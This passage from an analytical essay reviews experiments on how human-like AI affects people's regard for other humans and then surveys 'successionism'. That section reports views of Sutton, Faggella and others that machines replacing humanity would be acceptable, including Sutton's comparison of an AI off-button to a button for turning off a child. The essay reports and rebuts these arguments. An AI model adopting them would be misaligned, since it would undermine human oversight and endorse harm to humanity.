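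Killmister thinks that being human is partly a social position, which people hold because others treat them in certain ways, such as giving them a name and marking their death. On her account, when institutions routinely fail to treat some people this way and nobody objects, the community gradually stops regarding them as owed such treatment. Low standing would then be a result of neglect as well as a cause of it. For example, an office that began handling claimants as case numbers only because it was cheaper could lower their standing, even if nobody had first decided that they were worth less.

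## Experiments on how human-like machines change views of people

If human-like machines made other people seem less human, they might make exploitation and neglect easier to accept. To test this, psychologists show some participants a machine that seems to have feelings and others a machine that seems less human, then ask both groups how they view people.

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill, who study consumer behaviour, ran the most direct tests. *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) reports five main experiments and three supplementary ones, all with paid online participants. Kim and McGill registered their plans for the main experiments before collecting data, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

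### A dancing robot and the workers' lunch

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a short film of Atlas, a two-legged robot. One group saw it dance to music, and the other saw it do parkour. Both groups then read the same description of its work in search and rescue. In what looked like a separate survey, they then judged three changes that an employer might make: replacing factory workers' lunches with a 400-calorie nutrition drink, housing workers in stacked capsules just high enough to sit up in, and making warehouse staff wear a wristband that tracks and steers their movements.

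Support for these changes, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.04 among people who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among those who had seen it do parkour. Both groups opposed the changes on average, so the dance only weakened their opposition. The standardised difference (*d*, the gap divided by the typical spread of answers) was 0.38, which is fairly small. For the wristband alone, the difference could easily have been due to chance. People who saw the dance liked humans in general as much as the others did and had no greater desire for power. But they attributed slightly more mind to the robot, which statistically accounted for part of their greater tolerance of poor working conditions.

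A supplementary experiment with 202 people had a similar result with a "smart mirror" for home exercise. Participants who read about its encouraging messages supported the changes more than those who read about how accurately it measured posture.

Kim and McGill explain these results by *assimilation*. An example fresh in someone's mind can make them judge a whole category as more like it, if the example seems fairly typical. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one caught in a scandal. An extreme example can have the opposite effect, called *contrast*, because people use it as a standard of comparison. In one study they cite, people thought themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

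On this account, a robot that seems to have feelings is similar enough to a person to affect how people view humans. People still attribute less mind to the robot than to a human, so as their view of the robot rises, their view of humans falls slightly towards it. This likeness route to devaluation doesn't require anyone to think that the robot is better than a person.

### X-ray vision and an artificial therapist

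The second experiment used the same films with 451 people, half of whom also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays and look through thick walls. Participants then imagined a stranger on the street and rated them on eight statements. Four concerned warmth and depth (for example, that the stranger would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot"), and four concerned reason and refinement (such as that the stranger would lack self-restraint, like an animal). Higher scores meant more dehumanisation.

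With the ordinary description, the dancing robot led to more dehumanisation than the robot doing parkour (3.32 against 2.99), but when the description included X-ray vision, the dancing robot led to less (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill had predicted this reversal because they expected people to see a robot with such strange powers as belonging to a different category, and so to contrast humans with it.

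The experiment also tested whether people think less of humans because machines outclass them. If so, believing that the robot had X-ray vision should have increased dehumanisation. It had no clear effect on people who saw the parkour, and it made people who saw the dance think more highly of the stranger. This is evidence against that explanation, but only for eyesight, and few people think their worth depends on how well they see. A machine that reasoned or behaved better than people might have a different effect.

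The third experiment came closer to testing reasoning. Kim and McGill showed each of 651 people an advertisement for one of three fictional services. EmpathicMind was an artificial therapist that detected subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnosed mental illness from brain scans and records, and Mind Pre-check only summarised patients' questionnaires. Dehumanisation of a stranger averaged 3.12 after the therapist advertisement, 2.92 after the one for the diagnostic system and 2.86 after the one for the questionnaire program. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Participants thought the diagnostic system was more capable of thought and planning than the questionnaire program, but this did not lower their view of people. However, the advertisement presented InsightMind as an aid to doctors and did not claim that it was better than them.

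The therapist mainly increased mechanistic dehumanisation, the denial of warmth and emotional depth (3.13, against 2.77 for the questionnaire program). The difference in animalistic dehumanisation, the denial of reason and refinement, was smaller and not quite significant (3.10 against 2.94). Kim and McGill think that assimilation can work trait by trait. The therapist differed from the diagnostic system mostly in how far participants thought it could feel, so they lowered their view of people on that trait. The pattern was clearer in a supplementary experiment with 127 people, which found a large difference in mechanistic dehumanisation and almost none in animalistic.

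The robot experiment shows this pattern less clearly. According to the appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization*, the dance significantly increased only mechanistic dehumanisation when the robot had ordinary vision, but significantly reduced only animalistic dehumanisation when it had X-ray vision. Answers to the four animalistic statements were also less consistent with one another than answers to the mechanistic ones, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The conclusion that human-like machines make people seem cold but not stupid therefore depends on the therapist experiment and one small supplementary study.

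Even so, these results fit the guess that likeness would contribute to the mechanistic form. They do not support the guess that elevation would contribute to the animalistic form, because adding superhuman vision to the dancing robot made the stranger seem less like an animal.

### Gift cards and donations

In the remaining two main experiments, participants had something to gain or lose. In the fourth, 280 people read an article about AI with one of two endings. One said that AI systems could "feel" people's emotions and respond with remarkable empathy, and the other said that they lacked any genuine emotional understanding. Participants then placed AI and an average person on a line from 0 (a pure object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Finally, they read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would want a gift card from Amazon or from Costco,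 another retailer, if they won a $25 prize. About 65 per cent of those who had read about empathetic AI chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others.

In the fifth experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. Some read that it adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs, and others that it summarised customers' details. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37 per cent of those who read about the emotionally sensitive assistant donated, compared with about 50 per cent of the others.

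| Average rating from 0 (object) to 100 (mature human) | After the less emotional AI | After the more emotional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth experiment: AI | 26.6 | 40.9 |
| Fourth experiment: average person | 83.4 | 77.8 |
| Fifth experiment: virtual assistant | 28.1 | 38.6 |
| Fifth experiment: human operator | 88.3 | 83.7 |

In both experiments the machine's rating rose more than twice as far as the person's fell. Participants still rated people about twice as human as the machines. This lower view of people is much milder than a slaveholder's contempt, but it seems to have been enough to change what some participants did with a gift card or 25 cents. The changes concern profiting from workers and failing to help them, as one would expect from earlier research on dehumanisation and violence.

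### How far to trust the effect

Eight experiments with several kinds of machine all found results in the same direction, which is good reason to take the effect seriously. There are also reasons to think the effect may be smaller than it looks, or that part of what the experiments measured may be a different effect.

One problem is that the fourth experiment had no baseline. Its article about unemotional AI praised human empathy and intuition, so it may have raised people's opinion of humans, while the other article had no effect. The supplementary version of the gift-card test provides slight evidence of this. About 93 per cent of participants chose Amazon after reading that AI could give emotional support, and 74 per cent after reading that it could never feel. When Kim and McGill gave 40 other people only the article about Amazon's warehouses, 80 per cent chose Amazon. That figure is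 between the other two, but a group of 40 is too small to show which article changed opinion more.

The largest supplementary experiment raises the same doubt. Its 844 participants read about a website for buying furniture. Some versions had an AI designer, and some had a friendly mascot called Mango that spoke in the first person. Participants then said how many of 5,000 reward points they would give to a housing charity.

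| | Plain | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Website with AI | 1,716 | 1,318 |
| Website without AI | 1,401 | 1,641 |

Kim and McGill emphasise that people gave less after seeing the human-like AI than after seeing the plain AI. But people who saw the human-like AI gave almost as much as those who saw a plain website with no AI, and the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The group that saw the plain AI was the unusually generous one, so the result could mean that a machine-like AI makes people more generous, rather than that a human-like one makes them less so.

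The descriptions also differed in ways unrelated to seeing people as less human. Someone who has just read glowing praise of AI may feel friendlier towards a technology company such as Amazon. In the donation experiment, only the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned that the assistant might connect the customer to a human operator, which reminded participants of the people they could then help.

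The statistics also give some reason for caution. If the true effect on ratings of the human operator is exactly as large as the one in the fifth experiment (*d* = 0.23), a study with 331 people would detect it only about 55 per cent of the time. Several of the other effects are similar in size, so detecting an effect every time took some luck. Some reported figures are also slightly wrong. For one comparison in the therapist experiment, Kim and McGill give a p-value of 0.002, but their test statistic implies about 0.006. This error doesn't change the conclusion.

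The assimilation effect is probably real, but an independent replication should use much larger groups and add a control group that reads nothing about machines. It should also test how long the effect lasts, because Kim and McGill measured it within minutes and claim only that attitudes changed at least temporarily.

### Robots as outsiders

Seeing machines as alien might improve how people see one another. Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They reasoned that people treat members of their own group better, and that robots might remind people with different beliefs, such as Christians and Muslims, that they all belong to one group as flesh-and-blood humans.

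In one study, 323 people read either that robots were taking over more and more jobs or that the robot workforce was just a fad. Those who read about the rise of robots named slightly fewer groups they would refuse to live near, from a list of immigrants, gay people, and people of another race or religion (an average of 0.38, against 0.59). In another study, 599 people rated members of similar groups as possible doctors, politicians, managers, military commanders and partners for their children. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the people in these groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

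The fourth study measured discrimination in how people allocated hypothetical bonuses. Acting as treasurer of a future community, 729 participants set bonuses that could average $100 per worker. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When robots worked alongside the humans with roughly equal status, the gap was $1.29.

Some of this evidence is weak. In the first study, people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced, but the researchers had subtracted each participant's own average from their answers, which by itself tends to make correlations more negative. Rating a robot as a future son-in-law may briefly raise the ratings people give any human on the same scale, without changing their prejudices. In the fifth study, people who wrote about robot workers identified with more human groups than people who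 wrote about other things, but were no less prejudiced overall. A sixth study, with 607 people, did find less prejudice. The average effect across all six studies is small (*d* = 0.26) and close to those Kim and McGill found.

Data from outside the laboratory point in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues also studied 37 countries over 42 years and found that open prejudice increased more in those that automated fastest, partly because of unemployment. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, from the Association for Psychological Science, likewise describes how automation strains relations between native-born workers and the immigrants they see as competitors for jobs. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots may unite people who picture them as a separate group, such as humanoids in a factory, and divide people who think of automation as an economic force, such as self-checkout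 machines. This is plausible, but they leave it as a question for later research.

Jackson and colleagues measured differences in how people regard human groups, while Kim and McGill measured how people regard a stranger or an employee, so their findings may not conflict. A treasurer might pay Black and white workers equally and still pay all of them less. Human-like machines could therefore narrow the gaps in how people regard different groups while slightly lowering their regard for people in general.

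If robots do weaken divisions between human groups, they make it harder to repeat the regimes that ranked some humans above others. But weaker divisions would not protect against a loss of status shared by all humans.

### Redefining what matters about being human

People can also respond to machines by changing their idea of what makes someone human. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect" in a 2023 paper that reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They had people sort human attributes into those that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and those that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as morality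 and relationships as more essential to being human.

These participants seem to have been defending human standing. Persico warned that a dignity based on intelligence would pass to cleverer machines, and they moved away from basing dignity on intelligence when reminded of such machines. The article about trees is also a better control than those in most of Kim and McGill's experiments, because it was not about machines.

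The defence has drawbacks, though. Kim and McGill found that an emotionally capable AI made strangers seem colder and shallower, and Santoro and Monin found that people rated traits close to warmth and depth as more essential. Someone who showed both effects would think that feeling matters more to being human and that other people have less of it. People also differ in how much they have of the distinctive traits. Someone who defines humanity by relationships and personality may have trouble seeing it in a patient with advanced dementia, though the old emphasis on reason did not protect such patients either. These are inferences from separate studies, and testing them would require a study that measures both how essential people think a trait is and how much of it they think others have.

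The defence may not last if machines keep improving at conversation and companionship. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will go on finding ways to distinguish themselves from machines or get used to having a lot in common with them.

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, showed participants pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that looked almost exactly like people. Participants expected androids to do the most damage to humans as a group and to human identity. In the second of two studies, the researchers traced this to a feeling that androids blurred the line between humans and machines.

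Fear for human identity differs from a low opinion of people and may well reflect a high one, since people seldom worry about losing something they don't value. Kim and McGill deliberately left androids out of their experiments. They suggest that very human-like robots might feel so threatening that people would unite and see one another as *more* human. If so, views of people would not steadily worsen as machines became more human-like. The most dangerous machines would then be those that seem to have feelings without looking uncannily like us, a description that fits chatbots better than androids.

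The Atlas robot seemed to cause little alarm. In Kim and McGill's pretest, 80 people rated its threat to jobs and human identity at about 2.8 out of 7 on average, whether it danced or did parkour. In the experiment with X-ray vision, they also asked participants directly whether the robot lessened the value of human existence or made "people like me less important". Controlling for those answers did not remove the effect on how participants saw a stranger. Surveys that ask people whether machines devalue them could therefore miss this kind of devaluation, because it does not depend on feeling threatened.

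### Conversation and habit

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had people in ten countries chat freely with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. After about four minutes, 68 per cent of the 1,100 participants in the first study called it somewhat or completely humanlike. On similar scales, 78 per cent rated it as empathetic and 75 per cent as conscious.

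These figures suggest that live conversation makes machines seem much more human than a description does. Participants in Kim and McGill's therapist experiment rated EmpathicMind's capacity for feeling at only 2.13 out of 7, although the questions were too different for an exact comparison. If assimilation depends on how much mind people see in a machine, real chatbots could have a stronger effect than the advertisements did. But the theory also implies that this effect would disappear if people came to think a chatbot was as warm as a human, because assimilation lowers ratings of people only when the machine is rated lower than they are.

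In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's style for 2,400 people in six countries. The more human-like version had a name, used informal language and emojis, varied its response speed and behaved warmly. Participants rated it as more humanlike overall, but not as more conscious or intelligent. The changes together had a clear effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Effects on trust and engagement also varied between countries. The researchers did not ask how participants saw other people, but their results show that an effect found in one online sample may not appear everywhere. They also suggest that a chatty style and apparent consciousness may affect views of people differently.

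*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that separated two qualities often combined in stories about AI. The experiments described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both, or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to increase how much mind people saw in the AI and their moral concern for AI, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. The first result fits Kim and McGill's finding that apparent feelings do more than intelligence to make a machine seem human. The second suggests that placing machines above people, at least in authority, may cause fear, whereas making them resemble people causes assimilation. But these experiments measured what people thought of AI, and concern for machines could increase without people being valued less.

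Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, propose a different way machines could affect how people treat one another. They argue that when a machine seems conscious, people use the same mental habits with it as with humans, so whatever behaviour they practise on the machine, kind or unkind, can carry over to people. For example, someone who bullies a lifelike assistant every day might become ruder to colleagues. They base this argument on earlier research, not on an experiment testing the prediction.

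Carry-over and assimilation would have different remedies. If carry-over is the main problem, users should treat human-like machines politely, and companies might design machines that object to abuse. If assimilation is the main problem, politeness wouldn't help and could make it worse by encouraging people to see the machine as human. Companies would do better to make the difference between machines and people obvious. For example, Kim and McGill suggest that a business could tell customers when a chatbot is about to transfer them to a real person like themselves.

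Habits take time to form, so testing the carry-over idea requires longer studies. In a 2025 study, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. That link is a correlation, and the participants reported on themselves, but the average result offers some reassurance that daily use for a few weeks does not generally damage relationships. It doesn't show whether users cared less about strangers or employees, the people in Kim and McGill's experiments.

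### Whether concern for non-humans comes at people's expense

The experiments so far changed what participants thought about machines. Surveys can test whether people who already value non-humans highly tend to value humans less. In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) asked 985 people across three studies how much moral concern they had for various humans, animals and parts of nature. More than a third gave nature more moral worth than people from marginalised or stigmatised groups. These "tree-huggers" had no more moral concern in total than the "human-lovers", who valued those people above nature. The tree-huggers also attributed relatively more mind to animals and less to human outsiders.

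This resembles the pattern people fear with machines, in which sympathy moves from humans to something else. But surveys of this kind can't show that caring about forests makes anyone care less about outsiders. Someone who already disliked outsiders might turn to nature, or a third trait might explain both attitudes. Caring less about particular groups, as the tree-huggers did, also doesn't mean thinking less of human beings in general.

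Attitudes to nature may also be a poor guide to attitudes to machines. Few people think that a forest competes with them for jobs or resembles a person, and most have known since childhood that it is valuable. A comparable survey about AI would ask people how much they value AI systems, strangers and stigmatised groups, then ask them again after a year of using AI. If concern for machines grew first and concern for people fell afterwards, that would be stronger evidence than a correlation at one point in time.

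### What a test of ranking would need

None of these experiments places a machine above people in worth or authority. Kim and McGill's robot had a superior capacity, X-ray vision, but nobody ranked it higher because of it. Jackson and colleagues asked participants to consider a robot as a military commander, but no robot commanded anyone, and in the treasurer game they gave the robots roughly equal status. Pauketat and colleagues made an AI autonomous without giving it power over humans. Most of the other studies concern machines' likeness to people. The evidence on the psychological claim in step 3 therefore comes mainly from machines that resemble people, and hardly at all from machines that outrank them.

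A test of elevation would have to vary the system's rank while keeping its ability the same. One group could meet a system that excels at a task, and another could meet the same system after learning that it will decide how much each participant earns. For a third group, a respected institution could declare the system's judgement or interests more important than an ordinary person's. Researchers would need to check that participants accepted the ranking, since those who found it absurd would not have experienced the system as a superior. They should also run each condition with both a faceless system and a warm, talkative one, to separate the effects of elevation from those of human likeness.

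Two comparison groups would make the results much easier to interpret. One would meet no machine, to avoid the ambiguity of the gift-card results. The other would meet a human expert who held the same rank as the machine. If a human superior lowered people's view of one another just as much, the effect would not be due to the superior being artificial.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison. A drop in ratings of people's intelligence would show only a loss of esteem. A better measure would be whether participants respect another participant's refusal, or whether they let someone else do a tedious task for no pay so that they can earn more. These choices should involve real money and real people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.2 between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each, and more to find out whether rank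 has different effects for faceless and talkative machines.

Even a very good laboratory study would last a few hours or weeks, and participants could leave whenever they liked. Some workplaces come closer to a real ranking, because software already assigns shifts and assesses staff there. If a company introduced such a system at some branches before others, ideally in random order, researchers could compare how managers treated staff and how staff treated one another before and after the change. Some branches could have human supervisors with the same powers, which would make any difference easier to attribute to the machine.

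## People who want machines to succeed humanity, and their critics

Some technologists already willingly accept machines as superiors, which no participant in those experiments had to do. They expect machines to be better than we are and think we should be glad to hand the world over to them. *Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial beings to replace humanity. If ranking machines above people goes with a low view of people, successionists' statements should reflect that low view.

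The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer and future novelist, published a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would go on evolving until humans were the "inferior race", with less power and less self-control than the machines. He thought they would look after us as we look after horses and dogs, and that we would probably be better off than in our present wild state. He nevertheless called for war to the death against every machine. Butler was at least half joking, but his letter shows that someone can expect machines to surpass us, even morally, and still want to stop them.

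In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as our descendants. He expected that we would live off their work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* (1999), he described them as built "in our image and likeness" and advised us to bow out once we could no longer contribute.

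### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared prejudice against animals to racism and sexism. Forty years later, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of it for siding with humans against machines.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument as a guest at Musk's birthday celebrations in 2015, gives the fullest account of it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that these minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page called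 Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior just because it is made of silicon.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a similar quarrel, in which Musk answers that he is "pro-human", but Isaacson dates it to 2013. Neither account is from Page, who doesn't seem to have published one. Isaacson had Musk's cooperation, and Tegmark helped to run an institute to which Musk had given $10 million. Musk often cites the quarrel as a reason he helped to found OpenAI. The gist is probably right, since several people have told much the same story, but the exact words attributed to Page are less reliable.

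Page's accusation, even as his critics report it, is a weaker claim than that machines are superior. Someone who makes it could think that no mind should be ranked lower for being made of either silicon or carbon. Page went further only when he called digital life the desirable next step.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has made his case in public and under his own name. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why machines, or humans augmented by them, will inevitably take over:

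1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The claim that power goes to the most intelligent is the most doubtful of these. It fits humans' power over chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power.

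Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Patel accepted all four claims and still worried about which kind of succession we would get, and Sutton agreed that some outcomes would be worse than others. Sutton welcomes the change because he thinks it would be a great event from "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now an age of design is beginning. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it quickly. He thinks we should be proud of starting this age, and that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

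Patel replied that calling AIs part of humanity wouldn't remove the worry about giving them power, since the Nazis were human and we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. That is largely true, but people with little say over their rulers have a reason to want more, and succession could leave them with none.

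Sutton has gone further elsewhere. The National University of Singapore reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and to be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". For a *Wall Street Journal* essay, the journalist David Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton begins his answer by saying that he doesn't think there is anything sacred about human DNA. Landymore reports that he also told Price that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK."

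This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If AIs wiped out humanity, billions of people would die without having agreed to it. Sutton could say that he hopes for a voluntary succession and would only be resigned to a violent one, but most of the objections to succession are about the violent kind.

He also compares AIs to children, and asks whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. The comparison is a good one if AIs are conscious, but it leaves out why parents don't need the button. Children grow up slowly among stronger adults, laws will bind them later, and a child who turns out very badly cannot take over the world.

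### The "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, who heads the market research firm Emerj, wants people to deliberately build what he calls a worthy successor. He defines it as an intelligence so capable and valuable that we would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* presents him as fairly moderate on nearer-term issues. He wants "the right amount" of AI regulation and thinks the danger from election deepfakes is probably exaggerated.

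In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes attending a symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks we should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss that we can't imagine. The audience applauded loudly.

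Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in a sense live on. A biologist preferred to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would survive.

### The argument they share

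These advocates differ in tone and in detail, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Humans matter because they have some valuable capacity, such as intelligence or consciousness, and not because they are human.
2. Machines will have far more of that capacity.
3. A future with more of it is better, whoever has it.
4. So if machines replace us, nothing of value is lost, and much may be gained.

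Many people who reject the conclusion accept the first step. Buchanan, for instance, would have to count a machine that could give and answer reasons as a person. But he treated that capacity as something that qualifies each individual for respect, while in the third step it becomes something to maximize. A father who values his daughter for her wit and kindness doesn't think he could swap her for a wittier and kinder girl without losing anything. Getting from "people matter because they are conscious" to "more consciousness would make up for losing the people" requires something like the simple utilitarian view that individuals are containers for value.

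The second step is also less secure than it sounds, because the advocates don't agree on which capacity matters. Sutton talks mainly about intelligence and Faggella about consciousness. If consciousness is what matters, it would be lost if brilliant machines that felt nothing replaced us. Scott Alexander takes this possibility seriously in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, where he sets conditions for accepting AIs as our successors. He would want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about art, philosophy and curiosity for their own sake. He points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

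Alexander would accept succession if it met his conditions, but he doesn't campaign for it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are even further from Faggella's position. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They would plan a machine successor only as a contingency, so that something could pass on what we valued if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out. Their proposal doesn't rank machines above people.

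Others deny only that humans have a privileged claim. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, wrote that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken alone, that sentence is compatible with humans and machines sharing the world as equals, but according to Vox, the movement wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

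Transhumanists, who also attended the New York symposium, want some version of us to survive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that we need to "level up humans". The Nation (2026) reports that he expected a conflict if we didn't, ending with either the machines or us enslaved. Unlike Altman, who feared losing to machines, Faggella would gladly hand over to them.

### What would count as extinction

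Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "human". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word to include any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. On that definition, AIs that counted as our descendants could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of successionism, points out that people who say they want to avoid human extinction may therefore want incompatible things.

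Torres sorts views about human extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so it would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because we would lose what might have come later, such as future happiness, art or a finished science. *Pro-extinctionists* think a world without us would be better, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

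Successionists often reason like further-loss theorists. They care a great deal about how much value the future contains, and they think machines could supply it. They are quite unlike David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm and so would presumably not want conscious machines either.

Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Oddly, on that view Torres has no objection to a succession in which people freely stopped having children while machines carried on. Torres can still object strongly to any succession that killed or coerced people, as Sutton's violent case would. Anyone who also objects to a peaceful succession needs another reason.

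### What successionists think of people

Sutton and Faggella openly rank machines above people, at least in terms of what they expect machines to become. This is the ranking that step 2 of the argument about devaluation predicts. It is less clear whether they have a low view of people.

Some of their remarks about humanity are dismissive. Faggella told Price, in words Landymore quotes, that the eternal seat of moral value won't be "opposable thumbs". Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that many AI researchers think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour people over AI. But Sutton calls humans the most interesting part of the universe at present, and he regards AI as a human achievement to be proud of. He told Patel that humanity's collective record was not "super good", though humanity might still be the best thing there has been.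 In the terms used earlier, this criticism is a loss of appraisal respect. His remark that our extinction might be acceptable concerns recognition respect, because it gives little weight to the fact that those who would die are persons.

Sutton also explained why he is open to succession. He said that people who think the present situation is really good will be suspicious of change, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". So a low opinion of how humans have managed may have come first and made machine successors attractive to him. If this is common among successionists, they could think worse of people than others do without machines having caused it.

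Quotations are a poor guide to how common these views are. Price and Samuel were writing about the most startling people they could find, and Samuel had agreed not to quote anyone by name except the keynote speakers. Lanier thinks that few people hold the belief but that they are in very influential positions. Some of Samuel's reporting supports him. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's computer company.

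None of these people necessarily wants humanity replaced, however. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to the symposium to argue that AI should remain a tool, and investors often back a company for its computers rather than its founder's philosophy. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview in which Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry from San Francisco, describes finding many motives there, including real optimism about humanity, fear of a "permanent underclass" and belief in a worthy successor.

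Successionists' influence on events is harder still to establish. If a company paid its warehouse staff badly, an investor's remarks about cosmic evolution wouldn't explain why. One would need evidence that the belief affected the decision, such as internal documents or a change of policy that followed a change of leadership. The statements collected so far show that some well-placed people rank machines above humans, but not that anyone has been treated worse as a result.

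### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He agreed with people like Sutton that humans aren't important to the universe, but he thought nothing else was either, because the universe has no point of view. Things matter only from some point of view, and we have to start from our own. He concluded that we can care especially about human beings even though they don't matter to the universe.

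This is a strong reply to Sutton, who steps outside the human point of view and finds another that prefers intelligence. Landymore similarly complains that successionists treat humanity as expendable while also giving it a vital role in the cosmos as the stepping stone. Vox puts Williams's idea more simply, saying that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us".

Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who understand us very well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thought it would be reasonable to ask a human who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to substitute loyalty for thinking about what is right, and that he would rather be on the side that is in the right.

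Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, also bases her case on loyalty. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify, but she wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about her species. She would accept even very great differences if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as with the long line from our ape ancestors to us. She compares the kind of succession she rejects to a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. If extinction were almost certain anyway, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

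One reader objected that he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. A preference isn't justified just because it evolved. But most people who think carefully about their love for their families still approve of it, and they wouldn't approve of a taste for revenge. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued, without appealing to instinct, that valuing a particular thing includes wanting to keep it, even when one could exchange it for something somewhat better. If he is right, replacing humanity with something better would still involve a loss.

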